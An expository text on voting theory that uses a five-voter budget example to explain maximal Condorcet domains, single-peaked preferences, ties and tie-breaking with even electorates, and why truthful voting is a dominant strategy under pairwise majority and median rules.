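A Condorcet domain is one that guarantees the absence of cycles. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains for six options, treating domains that differ only in the names of the options as the same. A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any further ranking would make a cycle possible. Only 40 of these domains, including the single-peaked domain, satisfy value restriction purely because every three options include one that never comes last of the three.

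The single-peaked domain is not the largest either. The figures below for the largest domains come from *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026).

| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 |
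| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | at least 492 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 524,288 | at least 3,155,366 |

In 1978, Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain has more than 2^(m−1) rankings, the size of the single-peaked domain. Kim and Roush refuted this two years later with the domain of nine rankings for four options. Craven, who did not know about the earlier work, made the same conjecture in 1992, and Peter Fishburn refuted it with a new example for five options.

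Fishburn then found a general method, the alternating scheme. It numbers the options along an axis and applies a rule to every three of them. If the middle option of the three has an even number, no voter may rank it last among them, and if it has an odd number, no voter may rank it first. With the axis a, b, c, d, this allows nine rankings: abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca and dcba. The drawback is that c can never be anyone's favourite.

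For eight options, Fishburn's recipe gives 222 rankings. In *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023) used a supercomputer to show that the maximum is 224 and that all domains of that size are the same apart from how the options are labelled. Eight is the largest number of options for which anyone knows the exact maximum.

The size of a domain is a poor measure of how freely voters can express their views, though mathematicians have looked for large domains partly because they seem to allow more freedom. Faliszewski and colleagues instead measure the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest ranking in the domain. A domain that needs fewer swaps covers the range of possible opinions better. By this measure, the domain with 224 rankings does worse than some with only 128, which are built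 from nested groups of options like the coastal and inland sites. Across all the maximal domains for six options, the correlation between size and coverage is only 0.345.

Puppe (2017), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, identifies what distinguishes the single-peaked domain from all the others. It has three properties:

- Every option is first in at least one ranking.
- Two of the rankings are exact opposites.
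- Any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time, without ever leaving the domain.

Puppe proves that a Condorcet domain with all three properties must be single-peaked. If it is also maximal, it consists of all the single-peaked rankings on some axis.

Any three options can be labelled x, y and z so that one of the two opposite rankings orders them xyz and the other zyx. A chain of swaps leads from xyz to zyx. The first swap that changes the order of these options gives either yxz or xzy. The domain cannot contain both, because together with zyx they would produce a cycle. If the swap gives xzy, the chain must continue through zxy, and y never comes first among the three. This contradicts the first property, which requires y to be first in some ranking. So the swap gives yxz, the chain continues through yzx, and y never comes last. This is true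 of every three options, so no ranking in the domain has a valley when either of the two opposite rankings is the axis.

Any domain larger than the single-peaked one therefore lacks at least one of these properties. The nine rankings for four options lack the first property, because c never comes first. The domain of 224 rankings contains no two opposite rankings, and Karpov and colleagues report that only four of its eight options ever come first. In the largest domains they found for twenty options, only five or six options ever come first. An organiser relying on such a domain would need to know before the vote that most of the options are nobody's favourite.

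## Preventing ties, and what an even number of voters changes

The ten pairwise elections among the five budgets produced no ties, although a single vote decided seven of them. There were no ties because the number of voters was odd and each voter had a strict preference between any two budgets, not because preferences were single-peaked.

### Why an odd number of strict rankings cannot tie

Suppose n voters compare options a and b, and q of them prefer b. If nobody is indifferent, the other n − q prefer a, so a leads by (n − q) − q = n − 2q votes. Because 2q is even, this margin is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. A tie is a margin of zero, so it requires an even number of voters, n = 2k, with k on each side. The smallest possible winning margin is one vote when n is odd and two when n is even.

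All the margins in a vote share this property, so the organiser can use it to check the count. With five complete ballots, every margin must be 1, 3 or 5. A margin of 2 means a preference is missing or somebody has miscounted. According to *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), if preferences are unrestricted, any set of margins that are all odd or all even can arise from some set of ballots.

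To guarantee a strict collective ranking, the organiser therefore needs both an odd number of voters, which prevents ties, and a shared axis, which prevents cycles. With neither condition, both problems can occur at once. In a six-voter example from Elkind and colleagues, a and b tie, while c beats d, d beats e and e beats c, each by 4–2.

### Four voters instead of five

Suppose V5, whose ranking is 50-40-30-20-10, misses the budget meeting.

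| Pairwise election | With V5 | Without V5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 | 20 wins 4–1 | 20 wins 3–1 |
| 10 against 30 | 30 wins 4–1 | 30 wins 3–1 |
| 10 against 40 | 40 wins 3–2 | tie 2–2 |
| 10 against 50 | 50 wins 3–2 | tie 2–2 |
| 20 against 30 | 30 wins 3–2 | tie 2–2 |
| 20 against 40 | 40 wins 3–2 | tie 2–2 |
| 20 against 50 | 20 wins 3–2 | 20 wins 3–1 |
| 30 against 40 | 30 wins 3–2 | 30 wins 3–1 |
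| 30 against 50 | 30 wins 3–2 | 30 wins 3–1 |
| 40 against 50 | 40 wins 4–1 | 40 wins 4–0 |

If one voter stays away, every margin changes by exactly one vote. This can turn a one-vote win into a tie, but it cannot reverse a result. With all five voters present, budget 30 won all its elections, so it remains unbeaten whichever voter stays away.

Budget 20 ties with both 30 and 40, so a ranking that gives tied budgets the same place would have to put all three together. But 30 beats 40 by 3–1. The ties are therefore intransitive, and no collective ranking matches the majority results, even one with shared places.

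Elkind and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two voters rank the options bac and two rank them cba. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Options a and b each tie with c, although all four voters prefer b to a. If the chair puts b against c and breaks the tie in favor of c, then puts c against a and breaks that tie in favor of a, the committee ends up with a, which every member likes less than b.

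An organiser can avoid such results by choosing only among the weak Condorcet winners, the options that no other option beats. If the 2k voters are ordered by their peaks on the shared axis, with l the peak of voter k and r the peak of voter k + 1, the weak Condorcet winners are exactly the options from l to r, including both ends.

The reasoning is the same as for the median voter. Any option in this interval gets the votes of voters k + 1 to 2k against anything on its left, and those of voters 1 to k against anything on its right, so nothing beats it. An option to the left of l loses to l, because the k + 1 voters from k to 2k all prefer l. Likewise, an option to the right of r loses to r.

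Without V5, the two middle peaks are 20 and 30, so these are the weak Condorcet winners. If V3 does not vote instead, the remaining peaks are 10, 20, 40 and 50. The weak Condorcet winners are then 20, 30 and 40, each of which ties with the other two. Budget 30 is included even though it is no longer anyone's favourite.

If the two middle voters have the same peak, the interval contains one option, which beats all the others, so an even number of voters can still produce a Condorcet winner. *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (2022), however, considers policies that are points in a continuous space. It shows that, under the usual assumptions of spatial voting models, if the number of voters is even and exactly one policy in the interior of the space is unbeaten, that policy always ties with another. With an odd number of voters, a sole unbeaten policy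 beats all the others.

Wins are transitive, even though ties can be intransitive. If a beats b and b beats c, then a also beats c. Suppose instead that there are 2k voters and a does not beat c. Then at least k + 1 voters prefer a to b, at least k + 1 prefer b to c, and at least k prefer c to a. The sizes of any two of these groups add up to more than 2k, so the two groups share a voter, and the earlier proof against cycles of three applies unchanged.

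This argument does not extend to ties, because two groups of exactly k voters need not share a member. In all four budget ties, V1 and V2 are on one side and V3 and V4 are on the other.

### Breaking ties without creating a cycle

An organiser who needs a full ranking can settle every tie with one extra ranking that is single-peaked on the same axis. With an even number of voters, every win is by at least two votes, so this has the same effect as adding a voter who holds that ranking. The number of voters is then odd and all their rankings are single-peaked, so the results form a strict ranking.

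The reserve ranking can affect the winner. With V5 absent, if the smaller budget wins every tie, the effect is the same as adding a voter with the ranking 10-20-30-40-50, and the collective ranking becomes 20-30-10-40-50. If the larger budget wins every tie, the effect is the same as bringing V5 back, and the collective ranking becomes 30-40-20-50-10. In general, the peak of the reserve ranking wins if it is a weak Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the weak Condorcet winner closest to that peak on the axis wins.

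A tie-breaking order that is not single-peaked can create a cycle. Suppose the committee breaks ties among budgets of 20, 30 and 40 by the order 40-20-30. Then 20 defeats 30 and 40 defeats 20, both on the tie-break, but 30 beats 40 by 3–1. The order ranks 30 last even though it lies between 20 and 40, so it acts like an extra voter whose preferences are not single-peaked. Alphabetical order carries the same risk when the options are candidates, because there is no reason to expect it to match the political axis.

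Tossing a coin for each tied pair is no safer. The four budget ties can be broken in sixteen ways, and eight of these produce a cycle, so the committee has an even chance of ending up with one. The committee would do better to draw one of the submitted ballots at random and use it to break all the ties. If the ballots are single-peaked, so is the one drawn. In this example, 20 wins if the ballot drawn is V1's or V2's, and 30 wins if it is V3's or V4's.

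A chair's casting vote prevents both ties and cycles if the chair breaks every tie by the same single-peaked ranking. If the chair instead decides each tie separately to influence the final result, a cycle can arise. A member could also abstain to make the number of voters odd. This prevents ties and cycles too, but every vote that would have been tied then goes against that member.

No method of breaking ties can treat all voters and all options alike and always pick a single winner without using chance. Suppose two voters prefer a and two prefer b. If the method treats voters alike, the result depends only on the count, which is 2–2. If it treats options alike, swapping their names must also swap the winner. But the count is still 2–2 after the swap, so the winner cannot change. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, therefore lets majority rule return both options when the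 vote is tied. To get a single winner without using chance, the organiser has to decide which voter or option to favour, and should announce this before the vote, partly because the tie rule can affect whether voters benefit from voting truthfully.

### Why odd electorates can still tie

An odd number of members does not guarantee an odd number of votes on every pair. Suppose all five budget voters attend, but V5 is indifferent between 20 and 30 and otherwise votes as before. V1 and V2 prefer 20 and V3 and V4 prefer 30, so the two budgets tie. 30 still beats 40 and 40 still beats 20, both by 3–2. Even the wins are no longer transitive, because 30 only ties with 20.

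If V4 is also indifferent between 20 and 30, then 20 beats 30 by 2–1. This creates a cycle in which 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40 and 40 beats 20. Among these three budgets, the voters' preferences match an example that Peter Fishburn published in 1973 and Elkind and colleagues reproduce. The earlier proof that single-peaked rankings cannot produce a cycle does not apply, because it assumes that every majority contains more than half the voters, and only two of the five prefer 20 to 30.

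The result is the same if V4 and V5 have a preference but do not record it. They may leave the comparison blank or, if the committee votes on one pair at a time, be out of the room for that vote. The same cycle also appears if they hand in short ballots, with V4 listing only 40 and 50 and V5 listing only 50 and 40, and the organiser treats the remaining budgets as tied.

*Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) discusses preferences of this kind, in which voters rank some options around their peak and are indifferent among the rest. It cites an example by Cantala that has no Condorcet winner, not even a weak one. The budget example with short ballots has none either.

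Part of the problem is how the organiser defines a majority. In Puppe's definition, an option wins only if more than half of all the voters strictly prefer it. Two votes out of five would not be enough for 20 to beat 30, so these budgets would tie and there would be no cycle. But the results would still not form a ranking, because 30 would beat 40 and 40 would beat 20, while 30 would only tie with 20.

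Puppe also gives a three-voter example of intransitive ties. The first voter is indifferent between a and b and puts c last. The second puts a first and is indifferent between b and c. The third ranks c first, b second and a last. Options a and b tie 1–1, as do b and c, but a beats c 2–1.

Some kinds of indifference are harmless. Black's original definition allowed a voter to be indifferent between two options on opposite sides of the peak. If V3 is indifferent between budgets 20 and 40 and the other voters have strict rankings, the two tie, but the collective result is still a ranking. Budget 30 comes first, 20 and 40 share second place, and 50 and 10 follow.

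Later writers also allowed a plateau, meaning several equally good favourites next to one another on the axis. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) cites proofs that majority wins remain transitive under either definition, but ties need not be. Suppose one voter ranks the options abc, another ranks them bca and a third is indifferent among all three. The third voter doesn't affect any comparison, so a ties with both b and c, although b beats c 2–0.

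Puppe proves exactly which indifferences an organiser can allow when the number of voters is odd and voters may hold any strict single-peaked ranking. No voter may be indifferent among more than two options at once, and every way of breaking a voter's ties must leave a single-peaked ranking. V3's indifference between 20 and 40 meets these conditions. V5's indifference between 20 and 30 does not, because ranking 20 above 30 would create a valley at 30.

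A reserve ranking does not safely resolve this kind of tie. Suppose only V5 is indifferent between 20 and 30, and the organiser breaks ties in favour of the smaller budget. Then 20 defeats 30, and the cycle returns. The argument for a reserve ranking requires every win to be by at least two votes, but here 30 beats 40 and 40 beats 20 by only one vote each.

The organiser should instead complete V5's ballot by ranking 30 above 20, the only order that fits the axis when the peak is 50. An indifferent voter loses nothing by this, and the five rankings are again strict and single-peaked.

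*Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* gives a method for completing a partial ballot when the axis is known and the ballot can be completed into a single-peaked ranking. The method fills the ranking one position at a time, from the bottom up. Each position goes to the rightmost unplaced option, unless the ballot ranks another unplaced option below it. In that case, the position goes to the leftmost unplaced option.

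V4's short ballot lists 40 and then 50. The only single-peaked ranking that fits puts 30 third, 20 fourth and 10 last, because the missing budgets all lie to the left of the peak. This recovers V4's full ranking. If options are missing on both sides of the peak, several rankings may fit, and it is better to ask the voter.

### How often ties happen

Pairwise ties are rare in large electorates. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, gives the probability of a tie when n is even and each voter independently prefers a to b with probability p. It is the number of ways to choose half the voters, multiplied by [p(1 − p)] to the power n/2. For large n, this is at most about √(2/(πn)), so when opinion is evenly divided (p = 1/2), quadrupling the electorate cuts the chance of a tie by about half. The table gives values from the exact formula.

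| Voters | Tie if p = 50% | Tie if p = 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.017% |

A slight lead for one option has little effect on the chance of a tie in a small committee, but makes a tie about 150 times less likely among a thousand voters. An organiser will rarely know p in advance. If every value of p is equally likely, the probability of a tie is exactly 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for a hundred voters.

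As pairwise ties become rarer, the distinction between weak and strict Condorcet winners matters less. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) notes that the probability of having a weak winner and the probability of having a strict winner approach the same limit.

Cycles can also cause ties for first place. Rules such as Copeland's choose the option with the most pairwise wins, and a cycle among three options gives each of them one win, even though no pairwise election is tied. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's formula for three options and completely random rankings implies that this happens about 8.8% of the time in very large electorates. It cannot happen with an odd number of single-peaked rankings, because every option then has a different number of wins.

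Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, found that under most of the voting rules studied, if the rankings are random, a tie for first place is either impossible or has a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. In real ranking data from the PrefLib collection, Xia found ties in 2.6% of elections under Copeland's rule, 1.6% under the Borda rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking, and 31.3% under the veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places. The veto figure was high because some of the elections had more options than voters.

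Even rare ties can cause trouble if the rules handle them badly. In the US presidential election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college. The House of Representatives had to break the tie, and it deadlocked 35 times before electing Jefferson. Xia also cites a provision in Alabama's election code that settles two-way ties for county and precinct offices by lot but does not cover ties among three or more candidates. Three-way ties can occur even on a shared axis, as one did among 20, 30 and 40 when V3 was absent.

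In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) measured how often American elections were close enough for one vote to matter. In congressional elections, one vote in 89,000 went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In state legislative elections, which are smaller, it was one in 15,000.

Theorists often avoid ties by assuming an odd number of voters. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) instead assumes a continuum of voters, one for each point between 0 and 1, and rules out indifference. A tie then requires exactly half the electorate to prefer one option to the other, which happens in only a negligible fraction of the possible distributions of preferences. This simplification is reasonable for a national election but not for a committee of four. If each member is equally likely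 to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, the committee will tie more than a third of the time.

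## Why a truthful ranking is a dominant strategy

V5 wants the largest possible budget, but the committee adopts 30, so V5 might hope to get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin give two reasons to want a rule under which no voter can ever gain by doing this. First, when voters misreport their preferences, the rule is applied to distorted inputs and no longer produces the intended outcomes. Second, strategic voting is a burden, because voters who have already had to study the options must also find out what the others want and how they will vote.

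A committee may adopt only the winner, or the whole collective ranking as a list of fallbacks. Truthful voting is a dominant strategy in both cases, but for the whole ranking this requires an assumption about which rankings a voter prefers.

### One pair at a time

Conitzer argues that a truthful ballot supports the voter's preferred option in every pairwise election. With two options, the argument is complete because the only possible lie is a vote for the option the voter likes less. With more options, a single ballot counts as a vote in every pairwise election, and the same reasoning applies to each.

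Suppose a voter prefers x to y, and k of the other voters rank x above y. A truthful ballot gives x a total of k + 1 votes, while a ballot that ranks y above x leaves x with k. If k votes are enough for x to win, so are k + 1. Any pairwise election that goes the voter's way after a false report would therefore also do so after a truthful one.

Let T be the set of pairs on which the collective ranking agrees with the voter's true ranking when the voter is truthful, and let F be the corresponding set when the voter submits some permitted false ranking. Since the argument holds for every pair, F is a subset of T. The argument also holds for every k, so F is a subset of T whatever the other voters report, which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

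In the budget example, V5 prefers the larger budget in every pair, and the collective ranking 30-40-20-50-10 agrees with V5 on six of the ten pairs. V5 already votes for the larger budget in the other four and loses, so a false ballot cannot add a vote there. It could only reverse pairs that V5 now wins, four of them by a single vote: 40 over 10, 50 over 10, 30 over 20 and 40 over 20. V1, who prefers the smaller budget in every pair, agrees with the result on four pairs and would lose three of them by switching sides.

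| Voter | Ballot | Collective ranking | Pairs that match the voter's true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| V5 | 50-40-30-20-10 (true) | 30-40-20-50-10 | 6 |
| V5 | 40-50-30-20-10 | 30-40-20-50-10 | 6 |
| V5 | 30-20-10-40-50 | 30-20-10-40-50 | 3 |
| V5 | 10-20-30-40-50 | 20-30-10-40-50 | 2 |
| V1 | 10-20-30-40-50 (true) | 30-40-20-50-10 | 4 |
| V1 | 20-10-30-40-50 | 30-40-20-50-10 | 4 |
| V1 | 30-40-50-20-10 | 30-40-50-20-10 | 3 |
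| V1 | 50-40-30-20-10 | 40-50-30-20-10 | 1 |

Each voter has fifteen false ballots that are single-peaked on the axis. If V5 casts one, the result stays the same in five cases and gets worse for V5 in ten. If V1 does, it stays the same in nine cases and gets worse for V1 in six.

Many lies are therefore harmless, but any lie is risky for a voter who does not know the other ballots. Suppose two of the other four voters rank the budgets from smallest to largest and two rank them from largest to smallest. Without the fifth voter, every pair is tied 2–2, so the fifth ballot becomes the collective ranking. Any lie then makes the collective ranking differ from the voter's own. Truthful voting is thus the only dominant strategy if the committee adopts the whole ranking.

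### When one collective ranking is better than another

Ballots record preferences over budgets, not over rankings of budgets. To conclude that V5 is no worse off with T than with F, we therefore have to assume that a voter is never worse off when a ranking agrees with their preferences on additional pairs and loses agreement on none.

Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, express this assumption through betweenness. One ranking lies between two others if it keeps every comparison on which those two agree. If a collective ranking lies between a voter's own ranking and some other result, it agrees with the voter on every comparison where the other result does, so the voter should prefer it to that result.

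In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, Bossert and Sprumont (2014) define a rule that produces rankings as strategy-proof if no voter can, by misreporting, change the collective ranking to one that lies between the truthful result and the voter's own ranking. This definition is fairly weak, because it allows a misreport that brings one pair into agreement with the voter's ranking and takes another out of agreement. Majority voting with single-peaked ballots satisfies a stronger condition. The truthful result always lies between the voter's own ranking and any ranking the voter could obtain by lying, so a voter acting alone never faces a trade-off between pairs.

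Such trade-offs are hard to judge. Athanasoglou and colleagues repeat an example that shows the limits of the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree. A professor ranks three job candidates ABC, and the department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who turns out to be available. BAC and ACB each differ from the professor's ranking on one pair. Yet ACB gives the professor a better hire if all three are available or if only A and B are, whereas BAC gives a better hire only if B and C are available without A.

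When the collective ranking serves as a list of fallbacks, more agreement with the voter's own ranking never leaves the voter worse off. Suppose some budgets turn out to be impossible and the committee adopts the highest-ranked one that remains. Call this budget t if the voter was truthful and f if the voter lied. If the voter preferred f to t, the collective ranking produced by the lie would agree with the voter on this pair, since it puts f above t. The one produced by truthful voting would then have to agree too, because it matches the voter on every pair where the other does. But it puts t above f, so the voter never prefers f to t, whichever budgets remain.

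The assumption can fail when voters care about more than the order of the options. In *An Interview with Michael Dummett* (Fara and Salles), the philosopher describes someone who wants a candidate to win, but would rather see another candidate elected than have the favourite win very narrowly. In a close race, that person may do better by voting against the favourite.

### When only the winner matters

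A committee that needs only a winner can use the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner. No voter can manipulate this rule, and the proof is so short that Campbell and Kelly (2003) call the result a folk theorem in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*.

Suppose x wins when a voter is truthful, but the voter prefers y. Then x beats y even though the voter ranks y above x. A false ballot cannot give y more votes against x, so x would still beat y, and y could not become the Condorcet winner.

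V5, for example, prefers both 40 and 50 to 30. But 30 beats both with the votes of V1, V2 and V3, which V5's ballot can't affect. V5 can change the winner only by reporting a peak of 10 or 20, which makes 20 win. V1 can change it only by reporting a peak of 40 or 50, which makes 40 win. In both cases, the voter likes the new winner less than 30.

Elkind and colleagues explain the same fact through the median peak. The median voter gets their favourite and has no reason to lie. A voter whose peak is to the left of the winner can't gain by lying either. If this voter reports a different peak that is also to the left, the median doesn't change. If they report a peak to the right, the median either stays the same or moves right, further from their true peak, which a voter with single-peaked preferences likes less. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to voters whose peak is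 to the right of the winner.

This second argument uses only the reported peaks, so the organiser can find the winner without full rankings. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting in which each ballot names only a peak. Choosing the median is one of several rules that make truthful voting a dominant strategy with such ballots.

Dasgupta and Maskin apply the idea to a public good that everyone pays for equally. Each citizen names a level p, the government provides the median level p*, and everyone pays a tax of cp*, where c is the cost per head of one unit. If citizens want more of both the public good and private consumption, and prefer balanced mixtures of the two to extremes, their preferences over p are single-peaked. Because each citizen reports only one number, no one can submit a ranking that isn't single-peaked.

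### Groups of voters

The same reasoning extends the folk theorem to coalitions. If every member of a group prefers y to the winner x, then x beat y even though they all voted for y. The group cannot add to y's votes, so y still loses to x. V4 and V5 both prefer 40 to 30, and V1 and V2 both prefer 20 to 30, but neither pair can overcome the three votes for 30 by coordinating their ballots. V1 and V5 can't agree on a replacement for 30 because their rankings are exact opposites.

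The theorem covers groups whose members all gain from the new winner itself, so it does not rule out bribery. V5 could pay V1 to report a peak of 50, which would make 40 win.

Manipulation by groups is harder to rule out when the outcome is a whole ranking. A group can reverse a pairwise result only if at least one member stops voting for the option they prefer in that pair. Every reversal therefore makes the result on that pair worse for some member, so no group can find a result that is better for all its members when results are compared only pair by pair. But members who care about different pairs can trade votes, each giving up a pair that matters less to them for one that matters more.

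Suppose V1 and V5 both submit the false ranking 40-30-20-10-50, which is single-peaked. The collective ranking changes from 30-40-20-50-10 to 40-30-20-10-50. Only two pairs change. 40 now ranks above 30, which V5 prefers and V1 does not, and 10 now ranks above 50, which V1 prefers and V5 does not. If V1 cares most about keeping the committee from falling back on 50, and V5 cares most about getting 40 adopted ahead of 30, both prefer the new ranking. Neither could have achieved this alone. The trade works only because the committee uses the lower part of the ranking. If only the winner counted, V1 would give up 30 for 40 and gain nothing.

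Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, in their model with a continuum of voters, no coalition can gain by misreporting its preferences under majority rule on any domain without Condorcet cycles. They note that for single-peaked preferences the result is implicit in Dummett and Farquharson's *Stability in voting* (1961). Dummett and Farquharson model voting as a game in which a majority can impose an outcome, and they ask when some outcome is stable, meaning that no majority would agree to replace it.

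Dummett and Farquharson's theorem requires that, among any three outcomes, there is one that no voter thinks worse than both of the others. There is then at least one outcome, which they called a top, such that no majority prefers another outcome to it. Dummett recalls in the interview with Fara and Salles that Farquharson had conjectured the theorem and asked him to prove it, which took some days.

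The condition is weaker than Black's because it permits more kinds of indifference. In *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, Salles counts thirteen ways to rank three options if ties are allowed. Black's condition, as Arrow formulated it, permits eight of these, and Dummett and Farquharson's permits ten. In each of the two additional rankings, the voter puts one outer option first and is indifferent between the middle option and the other outer option.

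V4 and V5 had such preferences when their indifference between 20 and 30 led to a cycle. In Dummett and Farquharson's game, an option needs the support of more than half of all the voters to defeat another, or of exactly half if a designated voter is among them. Budget 20 therefore no longer defeats 30, and 30 is a top.

### Which step needs which assumption

The central step in every proof is that withdrawing a vote from an option cannot help that option. This is true for any preferences and any number of voters. The other assumptions guarantee that there is an outcome to compare.

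The shared axis prevents cycles, so the pairwise results form a ranking and a winner exists. This must hold both when the voter is truthful and when the voter lies, so the voter's true and false rankings must both be single-peaked on the axis. The other voters' ballots must also be single-peaked on it, but they need not be honest. If a voter may submit a ranking with a valley, the lie may create a cycle, and the proofs do not cover that case.

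The pair-by-pair argument and the folk theorem also apply to other domains without cycles. For example, the residents choosing a factory site have no reason to lie if their number is odd and all ballots are single-dipped. But the argument from the median peak works only for single-peaked preferences.

With an odd number of voters and strict preferences, the outcome is unique. With an even number, whether truthful voting is a dominant strategy depends on how the committee breaks ties. If it uses a single-peaked reserve ranking fixed in advance, all the proofs still apply, because the ranking acts as one more voter. Truthful voting also remains a dominant strategy if the committee breaks ties with a submitted ballot drawn at random, because each voter's ballot then counts either once or twice, and a truthful ballot is best in both cases.

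A tie rule that depends on the ballots in other ways can reward lying. Suppose V3 is absent, and the committee adopts the budget halfway between the two middle peaks, rounding up if necessary. With truthful ballots the middle peaks are 20 and 40, so the committee adopts 30. If V4 reports V5's ranking instead, the middle peaks are 20 and 50. The halfway point is then 35, which the committee rounds up to 40, V4's favourite.

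If the organiser announces an axis in advance, voters can check whether their own ballots are permitted without knowing the others'. Campbell and Kelly study a larger domain, which contains every combination of rankings that has a Condorcet winner. The folk theorem still holds there, but whether a ballot is permitted depends on what everyone else submits.

When the domain includes only combinations of ballots that have a Condorcet winner, strategy-proofness can be a very weak requirement. With two voters, there is a Condorcet winner only if both have the same favourite. Campbell and Kelly point out that a rule which always elects the first voter's second choice is then strategy-proof, although both voters prefer their shared favourite. The first voter could get the favourite elected only by ranking it second, but then the two ballots would have different options at the top, and the domain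 excludes that combination.

They add that even a domain of single-peaked preferences has this drawback to some extent, since voters need to know which axis the others are using to tell whether their own ballot fits it. An organiser can solve this by printing the axis on the ballot. Elkind and colleagues also prefer to fix the axis when they discuss strategy-proof rules, because a false ballot could otherwise change which axis fits.

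### Why pairwise counting alone is not enough

Without a shared axis, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to pairwise voting, even though withdrawing a vote never helps, whatever the preferences. This is because a cycle leaves the committee without a Condorcet winner, and any method of choosing one of the options in the cycle gives somebody a reason to lie.

In the earlier example, three voters with rankings abc, bca and cab produce a majority cycle. If the committee resolves the cycle by electing a, the second voter, who ranks a last, can do better by reporting cba. Option c then beats both a and b by 2–1, so it is the Condorcet winner and the committee elects it. The lie reduces the number of pairwise results that agree with the second voter's true ranking from two to one, as the pair-by-pair argument implies, but the voter still gains because they prefer c to a.

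This could not have happened with a shared axis. Option c beat a even in the truthful count, but the committee elected a. When the pairwise results form a ranking, the winner beats every other option, so lying cannot help a voter elect an option they prefer to the winner.

Choosing a different winner for the cycle would not help. If the committee elects b, the third voter can report acb and get a. If it elects c, the first voter can report bac and get b. Whichever option the committee picks, the voter who ranks it last can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping their top two options. So one of these three voters can manipulate any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise picks a single option without using chance.

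Salles quotes Dummett and Farquharson's 1961 remark that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which a voter can never gain by voting strategically. Dummett thought this would be extremely hard to prove and did not attempt it. After Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved it, Dummett found another proof while preparing a book on voting procedures, and told Fara and Salles that it was probably no harder than the theorem in the 1961 paper.

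A voter can sometimes gain by lying even when the truthful ballots contain no cycle. Campbell and Kelly report that however a committee extends the Condorcet rule to all possible ballots, there is some case in which the truthful ballots have a Condorcet winner and a voter can still gain by lying. The lie must leave the ballots with no Condorcet winner because, by the folk theorem, a voter cannot gain by replacing one Condorcet winner with another.

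A voting rule that produces a whole ranking instead of a single winner can still reward untruthful voting. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bonkoungou for rules that treat all options alike and produce a ranking for every set of ballots. If voters may hold any preferences over collective rankings that respect betweenness, the only strategy-proof rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships. But with an odd number of voters and single-peaked ballots, majority voting is strategy-proof for all such preferences and gives every voter the same power.

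## Choosing a rule that keeps voters truthful

When preferences are single-peaked, it is safe to vote truthfully under pairwise majority voting, but not under every rule. In the example with three voters for abc, three for bac and one for cba, all the rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, yet the cba voter gained by putting b first when only first choices counted. An organiser who wants a different rule therefore has to check separately whether truthful voting is safe under it.

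### Borda points and averages

With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Suppose three voters rank the options abc, two rank them cba, and the committee breaks ties in favour of b.

| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 6 | 5 | 4 | a |
| One cba voter reports bca | 6 | 6 | 3 | b, on the tie-break |

The false ballot changes the winner from the voter's last choice to their second choice. The ballot is single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, so nobody could detect the lie by inspecting the ballots. If both cba voters report bca, b wins 7–6 without a tie-break.

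The lie works because the point gap between two options on a Borda ballot depends on how many others the voter ranks between them. The ballot cba gives b one point more than a, while bca gives it two more. In a pairwise election between a and b, either ballot counts as one vote for b.

Averaging the peaks also rewards lying. Suppose the budget committee can adopt any amount and chooses the mean of the five reported peaks. With truthful reports of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the mean is 30. If V4, whose peak is 40, reports 50, the mean rises to 32, which V4 prefers because it is between 30 and its peak. If the committee accepted reports above 50, V4 could report 90 and get exactly 40. V2, whose peak is 20, gains by lowering the mean. If V2 responds to V4's report of 50 by reporting 10, the mean returns to 30, the same result as if both had reported truthfully.

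Under the mean, a voter can move the result by reporting a more extreme peak, however far from the result their reported peak already is. The median avoids this flaw because, as shown earlier, a voter on one side of it cannot move it by reporting a peak further out on that side. Border and Jordan called rules with this property "uncompromising" in 1983.

### Medians with fixed extra ballots

The plain median is one of a family of rules that keep voters truthful. Moulin (1980) describes the whole family for ballots that name only a peak. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves the same theorems for any set of two or more options on a line, whether five budgets or every amount between two limits.

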